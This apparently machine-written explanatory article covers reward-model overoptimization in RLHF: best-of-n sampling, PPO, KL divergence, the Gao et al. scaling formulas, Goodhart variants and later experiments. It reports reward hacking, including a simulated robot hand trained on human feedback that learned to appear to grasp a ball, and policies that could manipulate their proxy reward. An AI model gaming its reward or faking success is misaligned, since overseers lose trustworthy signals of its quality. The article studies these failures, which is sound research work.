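# Reward-model overoptimization under best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning and repeated training rounds

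## Reward models, two ways to optimize them, and what a training round is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people like. People compare pairs of responses, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training moves the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. These scores only approximate what people want, so if developers optimize for them past some point, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse. This is called overoptimization. Where that point lies depends on the method of optimization, and it may move when developers repeat the whole process, as they routinely do. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training as of 2026. Some of that training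 rewards results that a program can verify, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Developers use learned reward models where quality is a matter of judgment.

### How comparisons become a score

For any prompt, a language model has a probability distribution over possible responses, called the policy in reinforcement learning. To train a reward model, developers sample two responses to the same prompt from the policy and ask an annotator which is better. In *Lecture 2* of the course that goes with the textbook, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks why the sky is blue. One response explains that air scatters short wavelengths more than long ones, and the other says only that it's "basically just physics".

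The reward model is usually a language model too, with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number for the whole response. The standard link between these numbers and the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

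The formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked when A scores 2 and B scores 1, and a 95% chance when A scores 4 and B scores 1. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B, and training changes the scores much more if the annotator picked B.

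The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. A raw score is therefore meaningless on its own, and researchers have to put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which set the pattern for most later work, shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average was zero. On that scale, a reward below zero is worse than the average with no optimization.

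A reward model's score can be wrong for several reasons. The model may be unable to fit what annotators respond to, or it may have fitted accidents in a limited set of comparisons. Lambert adds that what paid annotators choose may differ from what users of the finished product want. The model may also misjudge responses unlike any in its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of training data in which longer answers were always better. The reward model learns to favor length, but no response in the data is long enough to show where the benefit stops. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* adds that repeating certain rare tokens (fragments of text) can trigger flaws in the reward model.

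So the reward model's score is a proxy, usually called the proxy reward. The general principle is Goodhart's law, an adage from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the language model. It generates n responses to a prompt, scores each one, and returns the response with the highest proxy reward. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, best-of-4 returns the first. Each answer therefore requires n times as much generation.

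Best-of-n is simple but strong. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in WebGPT, a question-answering system that browsed the web, best-of-64 beat the version trained with reinforcement learning. Developers can also train this gain into the policy. In rejection sampling, they fine-tune the policy on the winning responses. Best-of-n distillation has a more exact target, training the policy so that its single responses have the same distribution as best-of-n choices.

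*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of overoptimization small enough to work through by hand. A policy has five possible outputs, a to e, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005 and true rewards 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The average true reward is 0.31. The proxy scores e highest. Choosing the output with the highest proxy score from a few draws raises true reward to about 0.68, because it shifts probability from a and b to c, the best output. With more draws, e appears more often and is chosen whenever it appears, so true reward falls toward 0.10, well below the initial average. A proxy that ranks the outputs in order from a (lowest) to e (highest) reproduces the peak at n = 8 draws, and true reward falls to 0.35 by n = 64.

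*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. The definition excludes cases where the proxy overstates the gain in true reward but true reward still rises.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The policy writes a complete response to a prompt from a training set, the reward model gives that response one score, and an update makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely and those in low-scoring responses less likely. The updated policy then writes the next batch of responses. Most experiments on this subject use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

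Most developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that training maximizes

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where KL is a measure of how much the policy has changed and β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert describes this as the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026. Gao and colleagues nevertheless set it to zero in all their runs except those that tested the penalty, because in those tests it widened the gap between the proxy reward and the quality that the proxy stands for.

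Best-of-n can only choose among responses sampled from the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the one before, so the policy can come to produce responses that were practically impossible at the start.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the optimized policy has changed from the starting policy. Researchers can estimate it by sampling responses from the optimized policy and averaging the difference between each response's log probability under that policy and its log probability under the starting policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and grows when the optimized policy favors responses that the starting policy rarely gave.

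Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a case with just two outcomes. The starting policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad answer half the time, and the reward model tells them apart. Best-of-4 returns the bad answer only if all four draws are bad, which has probability 1/16. The probabilities have gone from 1/2 and 1/2 to 15/16 and 1/16, and the divergence is

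KL = (15/16) × log(15/8) + (1/16) × log(1/8) = 0.59 − 0.13 = 0.46 nats

Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.73 instead. KL divergence is therefore not a true distance, which would be the same in both directions, though practitioners often call it "KL distance".

For small changes in the probabilities, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the KL. Gao and colleagues therefore plotted their results against d = √KL, where d loosely stands for distance, and others have done the same. In the two-outcome case, d is 0.68.

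For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no sampling:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The OpenAI post gives the intuition. A method that always returned a response from the top 1/n of the distribution would have a divergence of exactly log n. Best-of-n does roughly that, but its winner sometimes falls a little below the top 1/n, which lowers the divergence by just under one nat for large n.

| n | KL (nats) | d |
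|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. For best-of-4 in the two-outcome case, it gives 0.64 nats, while the true value is 0.46. The error grows with n because the formula keeps increasing, while the true value cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69. The formula is close to the true value when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice.

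The number of samples best-of-n needs rises quickly with the distance d. Going from d = 2 to d = 2.44 takes about seven times as many. OpenAI reported in the 2022 post that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to get that far. The same 10 nats need not bring the same improvement under both methods. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods, since a policy can drift in directions that have nothing to do with reward. Within one method, d is a good measure of optimization.

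### Replacing the human labelers

Finding where quality starts to fall requires fitting a curve to measurements of quality at many values of d. The differences in quality are often small, so each measurement takes many comparisons, and human labels are too expensive for this.

Gao and colleagues got around the problem by replacing the human annotators with a model. They chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. The researchers trained much smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, just as an ordinary reward model is trained on labels from people. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, which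 costs almost nothing. They found that gold reward rises with d and then falls, and later work builds on these curves.

Researchers still use this design, with larger models. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also ran a version with noisy labels, which is closer to how people behave. In that version, the gold model sometimes labels the worse response as better, with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

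The design can't capture any gap between the labels and what people want, because the gold model is right by definition. Human annotators sometimes choose a response that only looks good. Gao and colleagues cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. They call this a separate source of overoptimization and say that leaving it out is the main limitation of their study. They also note that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. If the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, a policy that exploits it raises both scores, and the result looks like an improvement. Both problems would make the gold curve more favorable than a careful person's ratings, so these experiments are better evidence for the shape of the decline than for its size in a real product.

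### Three kinds of repetition

A round is one cycle of sampling responses, scoring them and retraining the policy. Best-of-n counts as a round only when it is followed by distillation, because best-of-n alone doesn't retrain the policy. People use "iterative" for at least three different procedures, and there is no reason to expect overoptimization to behave the same way in all of them.

With a fixed reward model, every round optimizes the policy against the same scoring function, so the reward model's mistakes stay the same as the policy changes.

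The other two procedures retrain the reward model, and both are called iterated RLHF. They retrain it because it learned from an earlier policy's responses, and its scores are less reliable on the different responses the optimized policy now writes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), the latest policy writes two responses to each prompt, and annotators or a gold model label the pairs. The new comparisons either replace the old ones or are added to them. A new reward model, which starts from the same base model each time, is trained on the resulting data, and PPO then optimizes a policy against it.

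Training procedures also differ in which policy PPO starts from in each round. Retrain-and-reset starts from the original policy, discarding the last round's weights and keeping only the comparisons that round supplied. Retrain-and-carry-forward continues from the last round's policy, including any bad behavior it learned. Wolf and colleagues also tested a compromise that starts partway between the last round's starting policy and its resulting policy.

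A plot of gold reward against d can show how training could go wrong in each case. The horizontal axis must show d from the original starting policy, because if d were measured from the start of each round, carried-forward rounds would all begin at zero and look like resets. Suppose that in the first round gold reward peaks at 1.0 when d = 5 and falls to 0.7 by the time training stops at d = 8.

Overoptimization resets if gold reward rises again in the second round and recovers what it lost. After a policy reset, the gold-reward curve starts again at d = 0 and must reach at least 1.0 before falling. If the policy is carried forward, gold reward starts at 0.7 and must return to at least 1.0.

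It worsens if the curve itself deteriorates, for example if the second round peaks at 0.8 when d is only 4. Carried-forward rounds cover different ranges of d, so worsening there shows up as a steeper fall per unit of d.

Overoptimization compounds if one round's loss is added to the next. The second round starts at 0.7 and ends at 0.4, and the third ends at 0.1. This can happen without the slope getting steeper, as long as each round starts where the last one ended and keeps going down. Resetting the policy between rounds prevents the loss from carrying over through the weights, although errors could still carry over through the comparisons.

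Each round's curve may also peak higher and at a larger d than the one before. Overoptimization is then shrinking, even if every curve still ends in a decline.

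## The 2022 experiments and their two formulas

Most of what researchers know about the shape of a single round's curve goes back to experiments that Gao and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2022. They measured gold reward at many distances from the starting policy, under best-of-n and under reinforcement learning, and found that each method's results fit its own formula with two coefficients. Their models belong to the GPT-3 generation, and the largest policy has 6 billion parameters, so there is no reason to expect the coefficient values to hold for the models of 2026. Later researchers adopted and tested the formulas and the findings about how the coefficients change with the setup.

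### The models and the scores

The gold reward model came from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors supplied the human data by ranking four to nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI used reward models of 6 billion parameters because they saved a lot of compute and training at 175 billion could be unstable. In a separate test, similar reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose rankings were not in their training data about 70% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time, so the gold model is a decent substitute for one more labeler.

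Gao and colleagues started every policy from a pretrained GPT-3 model and fine-tuned it for two passes over human-written responses. Most experiments used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and one comparison added a 6-billion-parameter policy. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers also trained two smaller proxies but left them out of the analysis because they barely beat chance and did not fit the trend. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO with mostly default settings and warned that other settings might produce different trends.

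Gold rewards are measured in standard deviations above the starting policy's average. The gold model's labels did not show how close the two responses in each comparison were, so the proxies' scores came out on the wrong scale. The researchers rescaled these scores afterward to fit the gold model's probabilities on a validation set. The rescaling makes the gap between proxy and gold reward meaningful and cannot change which response best-of-n picks.

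The whole best-of-n curve can be estimated from one batch of responses, without fresh samples for each n. As OpenAI explains, the estimator considers every possible group of n responses within the batch, picks the response with the highest proxy reward in each group, and averages the gold rewards of those picks. For example, a batch of four responses contains six pairs. The response with the highest proxy reward is picked in three of them, the next in two, the third in one and the last in none. The estimate for best-of-2 is therefore the average of the four gold rewards with weights 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. For best-of-3, the weights are 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0.

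The resulting curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt looks much messier. Gao and colleagues give the winning responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with the 1.2-billion policy and a proxy of 12 million parameters:

| n | Winning response | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
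| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 selects the right answer. More sampling replaces it with a tornado, which has a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward below the starting average. In the last row, the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge. Most people would not, but the experiment cannot count this as a mistake.

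### One formula for each method

For best-of-n, the average gold reward follows

R = d(a − b d)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Each method has its own a and b, and their values depend on the proxy reward model.

In the best-of-n formula, the term a × d is what the gain would be if every step away from the starting policy added as much reward as the first. Reward should rise linearly at the start because, for small changes in the probabilities, average reward and d both grow in proportion to the change. The second term, b × d², is the loss, which is negligible at small d but later exceeds the gain because it grows with the square of the distance.

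The loss in the reinforcement learning formula is b × d × log d, which grows only a little faster than d, so gold reward turns downward much more gradually than in the best-of-n formula. The coefficient a is the initial slope in the best-of-n formula, but in the reinforcement learning formula it is the gold reward at d = 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

For d below 1, log d is negative, so the loss term adds to the reward. The curve's slope, a − b − b log d, grows without limit as d approaches zero. No real policy improves at an infinite rate, and "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" notes that the formula probably fails near the starting point. The paper also tests alternatives that avoid the problem. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gives a finite slope at zero, but it predicted the later part of the curve substantially worse. A power law, d(a − b d^c), needs a third coefficient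 c, and the best fits had a small c, making the curve almost the same as the logarithmic one. With c = 1 the power law is the best-of-n formula, so the two published formulas belong to one family and differ in how fast the loss grows.

The logarithm was chosen because it fit the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the same formula to methods that don't train a separate reward model and found that a quadratic in d fit its data about as well.

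### Where gold reward peaks

Both formulas give the peak exactly. The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2b d, which is zero at

d = a/(2b)

Putting this distance back into the formula gives a height of

R = a²/(4b)

(The caption of one chart in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope a − b − b log d is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

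d = exp(a/b − 1)

At that distance the bracket a − b log d equals b, and the height is simply

R = b d

The two curves behave differently, as can be seen with illustrative coefficients that are not the paper's. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at a height of 0.8 when d = 2, which is 4 nats, or n of about 148. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a height of about 0.90 when d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, which is about 20 nats.

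| d | KL (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 4.48 | 20 | – | 0.90 |
| 8 | 64 | – | 0.67 |

The dashes mark distances at which best-of-n would need more than a billion samples per response.

The shape of the decline does not depend on the coefficients. At twice the peak distance, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while reinforcement learning still has 61% of its maximum. Reinforcement learning loses its entire gain only at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance, which is 148 nats in the example. Overshooting the peak by a given proportion therefore loses a much smaller share of the maximum gain under reinforcement learning.

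Predicting the reinforcement learning peak is harder, though, because its distance depends exponentially on a/b. Suppose a better reward model lowers b by a tenth in both examples, from 0.20 to 0.18. The best-of-n peak moves from 4.0 to 4.9 nats and becomes 11% higher, while the reinforcement learning peak moves from 20 to 35 nats and becomes 19% higher. A similarly small error in the fitted coefficients would shift the predicted stopping point by about as much.

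### How well the formulas predict

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is a prediction made in advance. A good fit alone is weak evidence, because a curve with two free coefficients can easily fit a simple rise and fall. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and report that the formula still fit. Although this was sixty times as many samples, d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test extended the curve by about 30% on the axis that the formula uses.

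The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The researchers fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had chosen the formula after seeing complete runs. They also saw similarly shaped curves in WebGPT, but compared them only by eye.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found no comparable formula for the proxy reward. The proxy reward looks nearly linear in d, especially at larger distances, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly because they bend slightly. Refitting the gold formulas to proxy scores gave a much smaller b and underestimated the proxy reward at high KL. The proxy reward was therefore harder to predict than the gold reward, even though it is the one a developer can see during training.

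### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

To see what drives the coefficients, the researchers first varied the proxy's size while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit every proxy size, and only b changed. Under both methods, b shrinks as the proxy grows, so gold reward starts to fall later. Researchers can use this trend to estimate the peak for a proxy size they have not trained.

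Some of this improvement may come from the experiment's design. The largest proxy has half as many parameters as the gold model and the same architecture, so the two may share mistakes that do not show up in the gold score. Gao and colleagues added in the paper's 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning version that their method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that it probably underestimates more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The true b for the largest proxies could therefore be higher than measured.

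More training data also helped, but the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Always predicting a 50% chance gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and a proxy trained for one pass over 2,000 comparisons reached only 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered the loss to 0.684 and left gold reward unchanged. A proxy trained for one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reached a loss of 0.655 and performed substantially better, so the improvement came from more distinct comparisons rather than more training steps.

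Above the threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster as data increased, but they needed nearly as much data as small ones to reach it. The researchers note that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artifact of their setup. They could not describe how a and b depend on the amount of data as cleanly as they had for proxy size. An explicit law for data came only in 2026, from Aouad and colleagues.

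Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, even if one reached that loss by being larger and the other by seeing more data. Validation loss would then be a useful warning that is easy to measure. They compared it with gold reward at n = 1,000 across many combinations of proxy size and amount of data, and describe the result as weak evidence for the hypothesis.

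Policy size mattered less than they had expected. A larger policy might be better at finding a reward model's flaws, which would make gold reward peak earlier. They optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, as one would expect given that it had less room to improve. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same.

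The larger policy even moved less far from its starting point for a given number of reinforcement learning steps. One explanation the authors offer is that reinforcement learning reweights what the starting policy already does, and a larger policy only imitates the human-written examples more accurately. They also note that two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Why KL cannot compare the two methods

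In the example above, reinforcement learning peaks at five times the KL of best-of-n. The two methods accumulate KL in different ways, so this ratio can't be used to compare how much optimization they applied or how safe they are.

For best-of-n, KL grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 5 to 10 nats takes n from about 400 to about 60,000.

In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, the square root of KL, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Doubling KL from 5 to 10 nats therefore takes only about 41% more steps.

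Some of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning also has no effect on reward. Suppose the starting policy opens one response in ten with "Sure", and training makes it do so every time while leaving the rest of its behavior unchanged. The KL divergence rises by log 10, or 2.3 nats, which is more than the total for best-of-16, yet neither proxy nor gold reward need change. A small, well-aimed change to a policy can also alter its behavior substantially while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning takes far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to ruin it.

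The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning look considerably more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, which both methods maximize. Early on, reinforcement learning still needs a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but it later peaks at a higher gold reward.

This need not conflict with the WebGPT result, in which best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggests that best-of-64 did better partly because 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites.

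### A KL penalty works like early stopping

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a KL penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its responses close to those the reward model saw in training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning also used a KL penalty.

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, varying the penalty's strength from run to run. When they plotted gold reward against KL, the curves overlapped. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a smaller KL, but its gold reward there matched that of an unpenalized run at the same KL. In this experiment, a developer could therefore have gotten the same results by training without a penalty and stopping earlier. The penalty can still help a developer who cannot measure gold reward, because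 it limits how far the policy moves, but the developer must then guess how strong to make it instead of guessing when to stop.

At a given KL, runs with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but the same gold reward. In an online discussion of the work, a reader pointed out that the penalty must therefore produce different policies that happen to get the same gold reward. The reader also argued that the gold rewards cannot stay equal if the proxy nearly matches the gold model, because anything that raises proxy reward at a given KL must then raise gold reward too.

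Gao and colleagues had no firm explanation. They guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL and that the extra steps exploit the proxy further. They were less confident in this result than in the others. They had also seen it in other environments, but not under some other training settings.

PPO limits each update, which also slows the policy's drift from its starting point. The authors do not know why this indirect limit seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. "No penalty" in these experiments therefore means only no explicit penalty on distance from the starting policy, and the results may not hold for an algorithm without PPO's limit.

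### Reading the coefficients through Goodhart's law

The formulas describe the curves but don't explain them, so Gao and colleagues turned to *Categorizing variants of Goodhart's law*, in which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can fail once someone optimizes it.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise. Choosing a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected gold reward at a proxy reward of x is

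x × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

When the noise variance is one quarter of the gold variance, each extra unit of proxy reward brings 0.8 units of gold reward. The shortfall widens as optimization continues, but gold reward never falls, so this simple kind of regressional Goodhart cannot produce a peak. The paper associates the effect with the coefficient a. Proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d, and subtracting a from its slope gives the part of the apparent gain per unit of d that was noise.

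Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, where the relation between proxy and truth no longer holds. One example is the reward model that learned to favor length without ever seeing an answer that was too long. The authors expect this to be the main reason that gold reward falls, and they associate it with b. On this reading, b declines as the proxy gets larger because larger reward models remain accurate over a wider range of responses. The authors therefore predict that retraining the reward model over several rounds reduces the loss from b and leaves a unchanged.

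Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, so length correlates with quality in the comparisons, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative. A proxy that rewards length would then push the policy toward longer answers that are no better. The curves in these experiments would look much the same under regressional Goodhart, so they cannot be used to distinguish the two.

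The experiments do not separately test this interpretation of a and b. The argument that noise alone cannot cause a peak assumes that gold reward is normally distributed and that the noise is normal or tightly bounded. The authors acknowledge that a different kind of noise could also explain the decline. *Catastrophic Goodhart* later showed that if large errors are common enough, a policy can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the starting policy.

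This interpretation is also less natural for reinforcement learning, where a is the reward at d = 1 and so depends on the unit of KL. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats would move part of b into a. Another reader doubted that the effects separate so neatly. Gao and colleagues defended the separation for simple noise and agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. The paper says this was not expected in its experiments, because the models were not capable enough to carry out such a strategy. It calls it entirely plausible that later systems will be, and warns that the measured trends might then break down, so it advises caution in extrapolating from them. That caution matters more for the policies of 2026, which are far more capable than a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters.

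## Later experiments with a fixed reward model

Since 2022, researchers have seen quality rise and then fall with open models, other judges of quality and other ways of optimizing. The pattern is well established, but researchers have rarely tested the two formulas. In most later experiments they found a peak but did not fit a curve, and in some recent ones they found declines that neither formula describes.

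### More comparisons raise the peak slowly

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how gold reward depends on the amount of training data, so Aouad and colleagues looked for one. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public site where people compare chatbots. Their 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled 300 pairs of responses per prompt, and they trained proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n.

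This peak grew like a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the 0.6-billion proxy, that curve fit the peak with an R² of 0.992. A curve in log M fit almost as well (0.990), but curves in √M (0.803) and M (0.571) fit much worse.

The experiment is therefore good evidence of steeply diminishing returns but weak evidence for the exact form, because √(log M) and log M trace nearly the same curve over this range. If the two curves are scaled to agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most 4% of the total rise. √(log M) reaches half the rise at about 10,000 comparisons and log M at about 13,000. Even 3 million comparisons would separate them only slightly, with the peak gaining a further 30% of the original rise under √(log M) and 37% under log M.

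| Proxy | Labels | Method | R² for √(log M) | R² for log M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| 4B | Clean | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 |

In the noisy version, about a third of the labels differed from the clean ones. With those labels, log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M), but the difference isn't significant. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, tests across individual prompts favored √(log M). The researchers' theorem also supports that form, predicting it when gold rewards follow a normal distribution. In the four prompts they checked, the rewards had a longer tail of low scores, so the law seems to hold even when the distribution is somewhat different from normal.

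Increasing M, the number of comparisons, also increased the number of prompts and training updates. The researchers raised M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, and trained each proxy for one pass in batches of 600. The smallest proxy therefore saw two prompts and received one update, while the largest saw 1,000 prompts and received 500 updates. Some of the growth may come from the variety of prompts or from longer training. In the 2022 experiments, four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did no better than one, so longer training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

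Aouad and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stand-in for reinforcement learning, and the fits barely changed. They weighted each of the 8,192 responses to a prompt in proportion to exp(proxy reward / β) and averaged the gold rewards with those weights, without training a policy. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β would ideally arrive at this weighted distribution. But every response comes from the starting policy, and the KL divergence cannot exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats. Real training runs reach much larger divergences, so this agreement is not evidence for or against the reinforcement learning formula.

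The best-of-n formula also remains untested here. It gives the peak height as a²/(4b), which can grow because a rises, b falls, or both. Peak heights alone don't show which of these happened or how steeply gold reward falls after the peak.

### Fits to trained policies

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) is the clearest later test of the reinforcement learning formula, though it uses methods without a separate reward model. One of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the starting policy and lowering that of the rejected one. Researchers at Stanford and two other universities used DPO and two variants, each with seven strengths of the KL constraint, to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts.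 In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. Runs with a loose constraint often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The logarithmic formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n sampling, fit about as well. These fits support using d rather than KL as the horizontal axis, but they do not show that the formula for trained policies needs a logarithm.

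The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, one of the variants. In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a better reward model. This would explain the apparent conflict with the 2022 finding that policy size hardly matters.

*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler axis than d, the average gap between the log probabilities per token of preferred and rejected responses. The team trained models of 8 and 9 billion parameters with a related method and found that win rates improved and then fell as they let this gap grow. The paper proposes the gap as a replacement for KL because it can be computed without the starting policy.

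Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, came closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. Each policy kept generating new pairs of stories, a fixed judge picked the better story in each pair, and DPO trained the policy on the results. The judges were language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that wrote out their verdicts, some after reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit users' votes served as the gold model, and the researchers converted its verdicts into chess-style Elo ratings.

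With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the policy at step 460. By then, a policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the same judge was rated higher, at 542. Judges that gave only a verdict did better, and the policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge of this kind peaked at 961. Larger verdict-only judges helped even when they were bigger than the policy, in line with the 2022 results on proxy size.

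The gold judge was a verdict-only model trained in the same way as the verdict-only proxies, so shared mistakes may account for some of the advantage. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted both formulas to fully trained policies, though a brief search could have missed one. Raychev and colleagues report curve fits that they call descriptive, but they studied only online DPO, so their results cannot be used to compare the two methods. For PPO, the method most experiments use, the evidence for the logarithmic formula still comes mainly from the 2022 runs.

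### The same rise and fall, with no formula

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the 2022 experiments with open models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on human preferences. Gold reward followed similar trends under best-of-n and PPO, but the researchers compared the curves only by eye.

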